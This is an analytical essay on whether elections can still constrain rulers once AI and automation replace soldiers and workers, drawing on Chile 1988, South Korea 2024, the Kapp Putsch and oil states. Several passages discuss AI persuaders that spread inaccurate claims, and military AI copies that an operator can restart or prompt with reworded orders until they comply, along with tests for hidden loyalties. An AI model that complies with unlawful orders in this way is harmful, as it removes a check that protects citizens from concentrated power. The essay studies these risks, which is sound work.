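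The persuasion experiments partly support the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that how often a persuader was wrong had almost no connection with whether participants felt it had lied. In the 2025 British experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that cared only about winning would have little reason to correct its chatbot's mistakes.

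Electing representatives does not avoid this problem, because the same voters choose them. Judging a candidate may be harder than judging a single proposal, since the candidate will decide hundreds of questions, including some nobody has thought of yet. Voters also need less expertise for some questions than for others. Few people know what the right tax on new capital is, but many could form a sensible opinion on whether one person should command all of a country's armed machines. Specialists would still need to work out details such as which machines count as armed, and campaigners could hide a good deal in those details.

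Townhall says that democracy is valuable because it lets people consent to power and remove it, not because it produces right answers. This distinction was meant to limit voting, but it helps defenders of popular votes, because a check on concentrated power mainly requires that people can give or withdraw consent. Voters who often choose mediocre policies can still be useful if they reliably refuse to make anyone's power permanent, though whether they refuse depends a good deal on who asks them and how.

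### Whether votes have ever reached economic power

Many socialists have long argued that elections don't give voters control over the most important economic decisions. Owners decide where to invest and whom to employ, and a government of any party has to keep them reasonably content or unemployment will rise. On this view, automation would only complete the control that owners already have, and more frequent voting would not help.

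Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes a related argument about law. Companies first use the law to grow, for example by gathering training data in ways that are legal or arguably legal. They can move between countries, while the agencies that might restrain them are small and confined by borders. Governments are often their customers, and keep the details secret because they use the technology to watch their own citizens. Eventually the systems act in ways that are neither legal nor illegal, because an AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. Veitch thinks democracies and dictatorships are equally unable to control this.

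If that is right, a ruler could not rely on automated systems either, and the danger would be that nobody is in control. But Veitch's argument assumes rather quickly that what is true of the agent is also true of the people around it. Even if the threat of punishment cannot deter an algorithm, a court can fine the company that runs it or order a data centre to close, provided someone will carry out the order. Law-following AI, if it works, would also meet part of the objection, because it would obey without the threat of punishment.

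British taxes rose after poorer men gained the vote, and the Swiss voted against tax concessions to business. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the broader claim that votes never reached economic power. A radical critic can answer that Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute the extension of the British vote to fear of revolution. The British case shows that votes can redistribute a great deal of income when the rich fear revolution, but it is much less reassuring about a country where the rich have automated their defences.

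Radicals usually want to change who owns the economy. A popular vote is one way to do that, for example through an initiative that gives the public voting shares in AI companies. This objection is therefore partly an argument for using direct democracy on larger questions while people still have leverage.

### When machines shape the culture

Kulveit and colleagues raise a slower problem, which would remain even if every campaign were honest. They use "culture" to include beliefs, values and customs as well as art and media. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to disappear with them. This set a rough limit on how destructive a culture could become. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch, ideas could spread because they suited those systems or were hard to resist, whether or not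 they benefited people.

People would then sincerely want things that harmed them, and a government that closely followed their wishes would provide those things. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say it is unclear whether direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long term. They also see a danger in having the state regulate culture to protect its citizens, because the state would gain power over how citizens understood it.

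A cooling-off period is of little use against a change that takes a generation. The persuasion experiments are also limited evidence about such slow change, since they measured only one or a few conversations with strangers. Chatting with a campaign for 14 minutes is very different from confiding in the same AI companion for ten years. The effects in the experiments mostly faded within a year, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may talk to AI many times and that nobody yet knows whether repetition makes the effects last.

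Representatives grow up in the same culture as everyone else and have to win votes from people who share it. Electing them would delay the effect of a harmful change in values, perhaps by a few years, without preventing it. Rules that are hard to amend would delay it longer, but they would also make it harder to correct rules that turn out badly.

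## Whether a vote can bind rulers whose soldiers cannot refuse

A ruler who has lost a vote can stay in office only if enough armed people help or stand aside. Pessimists expect votes to stop binding rulers once machines can do those people's work, while supporters of early safeguards reply that machines could be built to refuse too. No ruler yet has an automated army, so the best evidence comes from rulers who tried to override a vote but could not get people in uniform to cooperate. Records of who refused and when are unusually good for Chile in 1988 and South Korea in 2024.

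### Chile, 5 October 1988

Augusto Pinochet, the head of Chile's army, seized power in 1973. The constitution he pushed through in 1980 made him president for eight years and required a yes-or-no vote in 1988 on whether he should have eight more. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, a commentary on declassified US documents, explains that the regime had scheduled this vote itself, contrary to the belief that Pinochet called it under foreign pressure. According to Ortuzar (2003), in *Derrotado en el plebiscito del 5 de octubre de 1988*, the regime had total control when it scheduled the vote and saw no sign that its opponents could unite.

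The Los Angeles Times' *Chilean Air Force Chief Backs Civilian to Succeed Pinochet* reports that two of Pinochet's fellow commanders, Fernando Matthei of the air force and Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy, spoke against his candidacy in the same week of 1987. The four commanders still nominated him unanimously five weeks before the plebiscite, according to Country Studies.

After years of work registering voters, the opposition parties campaigned together for No. They had 15 minutes of television late each evening. They also ran their own count, using tallies that volunteers passed on from polling stations, so the government could not simply invent a result. Some 98% of eligible Chileans voted, and No won by 54.7% to 43%, a margin of more than 800,000 votes.

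Pinochet's closest supporters had planned for a possible defeat. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chile* (1988), a summary dated the day before the vote, describes their plan to stage violence, provoke radicals into adding to it, and then declare a state of emergency and postpone the vote indefinitely. The agency expected the other commanders to resist if they found out. It also reported that most army officers thought the military should accept a No victory unless there was massive violence, which helps explain why the plan relied on violence.

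In the State Department's *Foreign Minister Garcia-Ambassador Barnes Discussion* (1988), the American ambassador, Harry Barnes, tells the foreign minister that his information about the plan came from senior Chilean army generals. American officials warned the ministries, the army, the junta and Pinochet, and also asked the British government to apply pressure.

On the night of the vote, the government announced that Yes was ahead and then stopped its hourly reports. A Chilean military informant later told the CIA that the plan was for Yes voters to come out to celebrate and the opposition to react angrily, so that the army would have to restore order. The plan required the police to lift a cordon that was keeping demonstrators off the capital's streets, and they refused. Opposition leaders had also asked their supporters to stay at home.

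Pinochet summoned the junta to the presidential palace at about one in the morning. On the way in, Matthei told reporters that No appeared to have won. The Department of Defense's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* (1988) describes this as a deliberate attempt to limit Pinochet's options. Pinochet had a document ready for the commanders to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of using them to have the armed forces seize the capital. His interior minister tried to argue that 43% was a win. Matthei refused to agree, and when Pinochet asked again, told him he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Rodolfo Stange, the head of the police, and Humberto Gordon, the army's representative on the junta, also refused when Pinochet asked them. At 2:15 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pinochet Loses by Big Margin in Chile* (1988), a deputy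 minister announced that No was ahead.

Chile's 1988 vote against Pinochet took effect because the police refused to lift their cordon and the other junta commanders refused to sign a decree giving him emergency powers. Nobody knows whether the army would have seized Santiago without their signatures, because Pinochet never ordered it to.

### How much rests on Matthei

Much of the evidence about the meeting may come from one man, Matthei. The Defense Department's report is marked as not finally evaluated intelligence, and parts of it clearly trace back to Matthei, who described his mission as defusing a bomb. Barnes, in an oral history from ADST, an American diplomatic studies association, recalls that he also heard about the draft proclamation from Matthei. The remaining account is Matthei's 2003 memoir, in which he says he tore the document to pieces. After more than a decade in a military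 junta, he had good reason to want people to remember him for that night.

The accounts also disagree about who refused. The Defense Department names Matthei, Stange and Gordon. The memoir, as Ortuzar summarises it, names Matthei, Stange and Merino, the head of the navy, whom MercoPress' *Pinochet's 1988 coup attempt* (2003) also includes. The difference matters because Gordon was an army general. If he refused, Pinochet had reason to doubt the army, his own service, which he needed far more than he needed the navy. The story of the police cordon has only one source, a CIA informant.

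Other parts of the story are better supported. Reporters heard Matthei concede, and television viewers could see that the results had stopped. Several people had described the plot before the vote. According to the National Security Archive (2018), they included an army brigadier general who passed a warning indirectly to an election-monitoring group.

American pressure may explain part of the outcome. The warnings threatened Chile's relations with the United States and its reputation, and probably made it easier for officers to refuse. A ruler with obedient machines would still have to consider such threats, but would not have to worry about frightened subordinates. Pinochet also kept considerable power after losing. He stayed at the head of the army until 1998, and the constitution prevented the new president from dismissing him. He therefore had less to gain from defying the vote, and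 even a moderate risk that officers would refuse might have been enough to deter him.

An honest count would not have been enough without the refusals. Swissinfo's *What Chile's 1988 referendum can teach democrats today* compares the Chilean opposition's parallel count with the one in Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. Nicolás Maduro's government insisted that it had won that election, and Venezuela's military leaders stood by him.

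### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law and lets the National Assembly demand its end by majority vote. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it late on 3 December 2024, his opponents controlled the Assembly, so his best chance of keeping martial law in force was to prevent the vote.

Lawmakers and special forces raced to the building. The soldiers' helicopters needed permission to enter Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because the crews would not explain clearly why they were coming. ICONnect Blog's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* puts the delay at 40 minutes. A timeline in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun has the helicopters waiting only 12 minutes and receiving clearance at about 11:11 p.m. The first refusal was at 10:46, so a delay of about 25 minutes would fit the times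 in both accounts.

The police chief ordered his officers to seal off the Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed over fences to get in. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where parliamentary aides tried to hold them back. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to drag out the people inside. According to The Korea Times (2025), the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said the order had been to bring out *yowon*, meaning commandos, and that people had misheard it as *euiwon*, meaning lawmakers. Kwak answered that there were no commandos inside at the time of the call. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Kwak halted the entry when his field commanders told him they could not proceed.

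At 1:01 a.m. all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. Yoon apparently did not intend to accept the vote. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports testimony from an officer named Oh, who overheard Yoon's calls to another commander. Oh testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, and that Yoon said he could declare martial law two or three more times. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the soldiers backed down when lawmakers told them the result, and at least one bowed in apology. The cabinet lifted the decree a few hours later.

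This vote was effective because special forces officers refused to drag lawmakers out while there were still too few to vote, and because the troops refused to carry on once it had passed. The colonel who held up the helicopters gave lawmakers more time, though nobody knows whether they needed it.

### What the courts have found since

Later trials have made the night look less heroic. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for their parts in the insurrection. They had sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians. Kwak, whose decision to stop probably did most to save the vote, received nine years. He was the only one of the five not to deny the charges, and according to CNA's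 *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* he regretted his "foolish orders".

Another officer had become famous for reportedly telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge on their way to the Assembly. *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that prosecutors indicted him in August 2026 and denied that he had refused orders. They had obtained evidence that he told soldiers waiting at the bridge to leave their guns behind and take batons. People who face prison for obeying have a strong motive to say they refused. The police chief's lawyer also says his client disobeyed Yoon three times, and calls this the core of the defence.

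The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, was more careful in its wording. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* shows the court accepting that Yoon had ordered troops to break down the door and pull people out. The court credited the Assembly's prompt vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. At the election commission, for example, soldiers who thought their orders illegal went to a convenience store and ate instant noodles, by one lawmaker's account. The court found that troops there did take staff members' phones and photograph the computer system, but they never removed the servers.

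Passivity would be difficult to reproduce in a machine. An officer can ask for clarification, move slowly or report that the doors are blocked, and nobody can prove that this was disobedience. Designers of military systems try to eliminate such behaviour. An AI system built to follow the law might well have refused to drag out legislators, because that is unlawful on almost any reading. It is much less clear that the system would have refused to fly troops into Seoul on what the president called an emergency mission. The Constitutional Court took until April to rule that the declaration of martial law was unlawful.

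Parts of Yoon's effort that needed fewer people met less resistance. Before declaring martial law, he had sent drones into North Korea. In December 2026 an appeals court found that the aim was to provoke a reaction that could justify martial law, and it reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korea's rubbish-filled balloons. After his impeachment, Yoon also used the presidential security service to obstruct his arrest, one of the offences for which he is serving a final seven-year sentence. Two episodes are limited evidence, and the drone crews may not have known the purpose of their flights. But the episodes fit the pessimists' expectation that fewer people have a reason and an opportunity to refuse when an operation is small or distant.

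Some of these findings could still change. On 26 January 2027, a court is due to rule on Yoon's appeal against a life sentence for rebellion. In November 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the former prime minister's conviction for helping to legitimise martial law, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help.

### Why soldiers watch one another

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world and interviewed people who had taken part in Ghana's. Singh argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers, so they try to join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters succeed by making victory look inevitable, so they hurry to a radio station. Senior commanders have an advantage because they can call meetings and control what other officers hear.

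Suppose that 20 commanders will each obey an unlawful order only if they expect at least half of the others to obey. They could all obey or all refuse, depending on what they expect of each other, even if their private opinions of the order are the same in both cases. The outcome therefore depends on a public event that shows each commander what the others are likely to do.

A vote can be such an event. Matthei's remark to reporters informed the public, and it also let every officer in Chile know that every other officer could hear that a member of the junta accepted defeat. The Korean lawmakers' unanimous vote probably had a similar effect on soldiers who were already hesitating. Votes can therefore constrain a ruler even when few soldiers care much about democracy. A secret or disputed result would do this less well, so Pinochet's government had a good reason to stop reporting the count.

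Machines would not need to watch one another in this way, so a ruler would not have to convince a thousand copies of a system that the other copies would obey. The announcement of a result would change their behaviour only if their designers had built them to respond to it. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would restore some of the vote's effect if it treated a certified result as settling who could give orders, but the ruler would then target whoever certified the result.

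### Soldiers facing crowds

People can also try to get soldiers to refuse orders by protesting in large numbers. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them aimed at removing a government or ending an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, and that large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to cause defections. A large, varied crowd probably includes some soldiers' relatives, and nonviolent protesters are less dangerous to soldiers.

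The figures do not prove that defections cause success. Some soldiers change sides because they see that the government is about to fall, and some governments fall without any defections, through strikes or the loss of business allies. But a government that is certain its forces will obey can outlast protests that would bring down another.

Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often in recent years. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones. Recent campaigns were also smaller, involving an average of 1.3% of the population at their peak, down from 2.7% in the 1990s. Soldiers and police were still human during this decline, so automation cannot be the only threat to protesters' leverage. Governments have learned other ways to deal with crowds, including surveillance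 that lets them arrest organisers early.

In Seoul, the soldiers stood within arm's reach of people shouting at them to withdraw. If the forces were automated, protesters would have no soldiers to win over. They could still appeal to the operators, but these might be a few carefully chosen people in a distant building.

### Whether mass armies brought the vote

According to an older and broader argument, ordinary men won the vote because states needed them as soldiers. Max Weber thought disciplined infantry was an important origin of democracy. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909. Britain gave the vote to all adult men in 1918, two years after introducing conscription, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men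 of that age to fight in Vietnam.

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning about revolution to war. A ruler who needs citizens to fight hard gives them the vote because they would not trust a promise to pay them after the war. Automation would remove this reason for granting the vote, because drones fight without being promised a reward.

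History fits the argument only loosely. Prussia had conscription for a century and kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of them from voting. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without having served as soldiers. Mass armies seem to have strengthened some people's claims to the vote, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for winning it.

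The period after mass armies shrank is more relevant to automation. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither has taken the vote away from the men it no longer needed. This is good evidence against the simple theory that people keep the vote only while the state wants them as soldiers. It is weaker evidence about automated forces, because a volunteer army of several hundred thousand still contains many people who could refuse orders. Ending mass service therefore did not remove the protection that worked in Santiago and Seoul.

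### Twenty commanders and one operator

The number of people who can refuse an order matters even if each of them is very likely to obey. Suppose a ruler needs all 20 commanders to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the order fails about 88% of the time. If a single operator with the same 10% chance of refusing can carry it out using machines, it fails only 10% of the time. The operator would need an 88% chance of refusing to be as good a safeguard as the 20 commanders.

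The example assumes that one refusal is enough to stop the plan. This is reasonable if every commander controls something essential, but many plans can survive a few refusals. If it took three refusals to stop this one, it would succeed 68% of the time, and if it took six, about 99%. A few reluctant officers are therefore little protection against a ruler who can proceed without them. Pinochet needed particular signatures, which made each refusal unusually powerful.

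Replacing the commanders with 20 copies of one AI model would not give 20 independent chances of refusal, because the copies share the same dispositions. If nobody knows whether the model would refuse this order, and the chance that it would is 10%, the copies will probably all refuse or all obey. The chance of obedience is then about 90%, whether there are 20 copies or a thousand. Copies can sometimes respond differently to the same request, because their outputs are partly random and their circumstances differ. This variation helps very little, because an operator can restart a copy that refuses or reword the order until it complies, whereas dismissing a general takes longer and is noticed by other generals.

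Human refusals are not independent either, as Singh's work implies. Commanders attend the same academies, hear the same rumours and wait to see what the others do. To allow for this, suppose that with probability *c* all 20 follow one common decision, and that otherwise each decides alone. The chance of refusal is 0.1 for each commander in both cases. The probability that all of them obey is then

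0.9*c* + 0.12(1 − *c*).

| Probability that all 20 decide together (*c*) | Probability that all 20 obey |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |

An army whose officers nearly always make the same choice offers hardly more protection than a single operator. The comparison between people and machines therefore depends on how strongly officers' decisions are correlated, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Chile and South Korea suggest that officers decide independently enough to matter, since some obeyed that night in Seoul while others stalled. But researchers remember these cases because the plans failed, and a sample of famous failures will make officers look more independent of one another than they are.

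Shared dispositions can also protect the public. If a model refused 95% of unlawful orders, and rewording an order made no difference, a force made up entirely of its copies would obey 5% of them, compared with 12% for the 20 independent commanders. If each model refused 10% of such orders, buying from three suppliers whose models really were independent, instead of from one, would reduce obedience from 90% to 73%. Each of the three models would need to refuse about half the time to match the 20 commanders.

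### Evidence that would settle the question

The decisive case would be a ruler who lost a vote while commanding forces that could act without many people's consent. If such a ruler tried to stay and succeeded, that would be an example of what pessimists predict. If several such rulers left peacefully, although everyone agreed that their forces would have obeyed them, that would be strong evidence that something besides soldiers' ability to refuse makes rulers accept the results of votes. Waiting for this evidence would be unwise, because a country whose ruler stayed might not get another vote.

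Historians could already gather some of this evidence by comparing what happened when rulers who relied on conscripts lost votes with what happened when the losers relied on foreign recruits or a privileged guard, whose ties to the public are weaker. If rulers accept defeat because their soldiers might refuse orders, the second group should have defied votes more often. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that rulers who expect to defy the public are the most likely to hire such forces.

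Testers could give a military AI system the orders that Yoon gave, in the same sequence and with a plausible legal opinion attached, in a scenario where the outcome of the vote is disputed. They would need to measure how often copies of the same model refuse together, whether models from different suppliers fail on the same orders, and how many times an order must be reworded before a model obeys. Poor results would be enough to show that the system should not replace soldiers, though a system that passed could still have a hidden loyalty.

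Even a perfectly obedient army might not be enough for a ruler to defy a vote. Pinochet and Yoon both governed countries whose factories, ports and offices depended on human workers. Each gave up before there was a long general strike, so we don't know what effect one would have had.

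## Whether a government that does not need its citizens' work still answers to them

Unlike Pinochet and Yoon, Wolfgang Kapp faced a general strike after he took over Berlin in March 1920. The German army would not fight his troops, but he gave up after four days, largely because too few people would work for him. No state has ever managed entirely without its people's work, so the evidence about governments that need it less comes mostly from states funded by oil.

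### A coup that few would work for

After the First World War, the Allies pressed Germany to disband the Free Corps, irregular units that had formed alongside the army. General Walther von Lüttwitz, a senior commander in Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, who ran agricultural credit banks in East Prussia, used the dispute to launch a coup they had long planned. Arnold Brecht, a civil servant at the chancellery, gives a close account in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966). As the rebels marched on the city, the defence minister asked his generals to resist. All but one advised against it, saying that the German army did not shoot at the German army. The cabinet fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. As it left, its press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike to pass to the newspapers.

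Brecht collected the chancellery's metal stamps and hid them in his coat, because he remembered how unconvincing the first decrees of the recent revolution had looked without them. Then a man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, the central bank refused to pay the plotters. By 15 March a strike had stopped Berlin's traffic and cut off its electricity, gas and water. Kapp gave up on 17 March.

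Brecht attributes the putsch's collapse equally to the shallowness of the plot, the resistance of the working classes and the loyalty of most senior officials. It all happened within four days, so nobody can say whether the strike would have been enough without the officials. Some army officers refused Kapp's orders, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin, 1920*, but the army as a whole did nothing to stop him.

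The compliance condition measures what citizens can withhold as a share of national output, but the Kapp Putsch suggests that this measure is too simple. A city cannot function for long without bank clerks and waterworks crews, though they produce only a small part of a country's output. A ruler who automated the power stations, water supply and payment system could therefore survive a strike long before machines did most of the country's work.

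The strike also had advantages that later ones might lack. The elected government was still free and had called for the strike, and the president had not appointed Kapp. Brecht points out that officials faced a harder choice twelve years later, when the president appointed the chancellors who destroyed German democracy. Strikers can also use their leverage against an elected government. The unions stayed out until 22 March to press their own demands, which weakened the government they had just rescued.

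### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil, and very little from taxing its people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which foreigners pay the money, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it. Because so few people produce the income, an oil economy is the nearest existing parallel to an automated one.

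Ross describes several ways such income could free a ruler from having to answer to the public. People who pay little tax may have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends. The government can buy support, keep independent groups from forming, and spend more on its security forces. Oil-based growth may also fail to produce an educated, specialised workforce, whose members would have more bargaining power.

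To test whether oil makes countries less democratic, Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, with democracy scored from 0 to 10. States whose oil exports made up a larger share of the economy had lower scores five years later, after allowing for income, the previous score, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score 1.5 points lower because of it.

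Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Ross notes that farming employs more people per dollar of exports and that most of the money goes to private owners. This fits the leverage argument, because a government that depends on farmers has to keep them willing to farm.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovers a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year. Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points on the democracy scale if the country's income per person is $800, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

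It was harder to establish how oil does this. Allowing for how much a government relied on ordinary taxes reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have significantly larger ones, so the extra money may have gone to better pay or equipment.

### Why a later study found no effect

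Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil, and a researcher who compares countries can mistake one of those differences for an effect of oil. Comparing each country with its own past can reduce this problem. When Ross did so, oil no longer had a significant effect, a result he reported in a footnote.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo took this approach much further, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for oil or other resources to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on such resources had benefited or been unaffected.

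Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data and argued that most of those two centuries could not be used to test the effects of oil. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person in today's terms, and only four did so in 1949. More importantly, foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and began to collect the money themselves.

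The timing matches the change in the data. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if "significant" means at least $500 per person instead of $100. The effect after 1980 remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past.

They also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries. Most of those countries became more democratic, but countries without oil became more democratic still, which a study of only oil producers would miss. In 2017 Lall, using a statistical method that fills in missing data instead of discarding incomplete records, also sided with Andersen and Ross.

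If oil money makes rulers less answerable, losing it should have the opposite effect. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by 9 percentage points on average, relative to the trend among oil producers. The rise was about 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests grew and elections became more competitive.

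This is some of the best evidence for the leverage argument, because it shows rulers becoming more accountable as their independent income shrinks. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about claiming cause and effect, since something else could have happened at the same time as each peak. Even after the change, the oil countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

### Where the debate stands

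Ross (2015) concluded from hundreds of studies that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. But Brooks and Kurtz, reading the same literature in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, thought that researchers were perhaps further from a consensus than a decade or more earlier. The review *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) suggests, based on recent work designed to separate cause from correlation, that the resource curse may be less widespread than people once believed.

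Smith and Waldner make the most specific challenge in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, arguing that any political curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and long-standing dictatorships in Mexico and Indonesia gave way to democracy despite their oil. Smith and Waldner even think oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

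Several oil-rich monarchies give reason to doubt that automation will be harmless. They rely on foreign workers for most private-sector jobs, so they need their own citizens' work less than almost any other government does. But they were monarchies before they had oil, and their history may explain their politics better than their labour market does.

Guyana is a more recent case. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. A government that lost a confidence vote in December 2018 delayed the required election for over a year. After the vote in March 2020, someone altered the tallies in the government's favour, and it did not concede for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame a winner-take-all system in an ethnically divided country rather than a resource curse, since politicians there had behaved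 similarly long before there was any oil. Their evidence covers only the first years of the boom, too short a time to show what happens once a government is used to not depending on taxes.

Based on these studies, income that doesn't depend on people's work probably helps existing dictatorships survive, at least when the government collects it. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. This counts against the strongest version of the "intelligence curse", though Drago and Laine note that oil states still need workers and soldiers.

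### Norway

Norway ranked sixteenth on Ross's list of the countries most dependent on oil exports, one place above Iran. Nearly all Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, more than half a century before the country found oil in the North Sea. Swenson and Schmoll treat Norway as the standard example of a consolidated democracy that is immune to the resource curse.

Norway also puts its oil income into a state fund that invests abroad, and advocates of public wealth funds often cite it as a model. Swenson and Schmoll doubt that such funds deserve the credit for results like Norway's. They suggest that countries may create these funds because their politicians are already willing to spend wisely, in which case another country could copy Norway's fund without getting the same results.

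Rich democracies are likely to be among the first countries to earn a large income from AI, which makes Norway a more relevant comparison than Nigeria. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government became richer and still needed its citizens. Norway's good record shows that an established democracy can handle a windfall, but it is weak evidence about a democracy whose citizens have lost their economic leverage.

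### What Alaskans voted for and what they kept

In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Permanent Fund, which receives a quarter of certain state revenues, mainly from oil. Four years later the legislature passed an ordinary law to pay residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Since 1982 all eligible residents have received equal dividends.

By 1999, falling oil prices and production had left Alaska with a deficit of $1 billion in a budget of $2.3 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Alaskan issues*. The state had no personal income tax or sales tax, and legislators had rejected proposals for an income tax. The fund held about $25 billion. The governor, a Democrat, and most of the Republican-controlled legislature wanted to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services.

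In an advisory vote in September, they asked voters whether the state should use part of the earnings to help balance its budget after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. Must Read Alaska's *Way-back machine* reproduces the question. The plan promised dividends of $1,700 in 1999 and 2000. Voters rejected it by 153,996 to 30,994, or 83% to 17%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. The result was not legally binding, but Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund* reported that the state's leaders would have to draw up a new budget plan.

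In 2016, with the state again short of money, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the transfer for dividends from about $1.36 billion to $696 million. Each eligible resident received $1,022, roughly half of what they had expected. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the legislature met the next month but did not vote on an override.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment and the dividend law together required the state to pay the full amount without yearly approval from the legislature. The court disagreed. Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017) explains that the amendment sent the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", so the court held that the usual budget process, including the governor's veto, applied to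 the money. The plaintiffs' side complained that governors and legislators could now ignore a law requiring them to pay dividends, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

The 1976 vote protected the savings, because politicians could not abolish the fund without changing the constitution, but it left the dividend unprotected because the amendment didn't mention it. The 1999 vote showed politicians how angry people would be if they touched the earnings, and this may have protected the dividend for some years. In 2016 the governor was able to halve it with a veto.

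Nobody defied a binding vote in Alaska, and Walker had a serious budget problem, so the case is weak evidence about a ruler who wants to avoid answering to voters. It does show that citizens who want a guaranteed share of some future income need to put the payment itself in the constitution, along with a formula for calculating it. The drawback of a rigid formula is that the state would have to pay even when schools and hospitals were short of money.

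The dividend also shaped what Alaskans used their votes for. In 1999 they voted to protect their own payment from a plan to fund public services, in a state that didn't tax their incomes. They closely watched at least the part of the budget that reached them as a cheque, although Ross's account of oil states suggests that people who pay little tax will be less attentive to how the government spends.

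### How AI income differs from oil income

When governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, the companies could not take the oil fields with them. A data centre is also hard to move once built, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere, and customers can use a model that runs in another country. Profits are even easier to move. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how multinational technology companies avoid tax by transferring ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

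A government might therefore lose the taxes its workers used to pay without gaining much from AI. It would resemble an oil-producing country before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the oil money. Andersen and Ross found no sign of a resource curse in that period, but they measured whether governments became more democratic, and a government could hold fair elections while a foreign company made many of the important decisions. The period since the 1970s may be a better guide for the few countries where the leading AI companies are based, because those governments would find it easier to take a share of the money.

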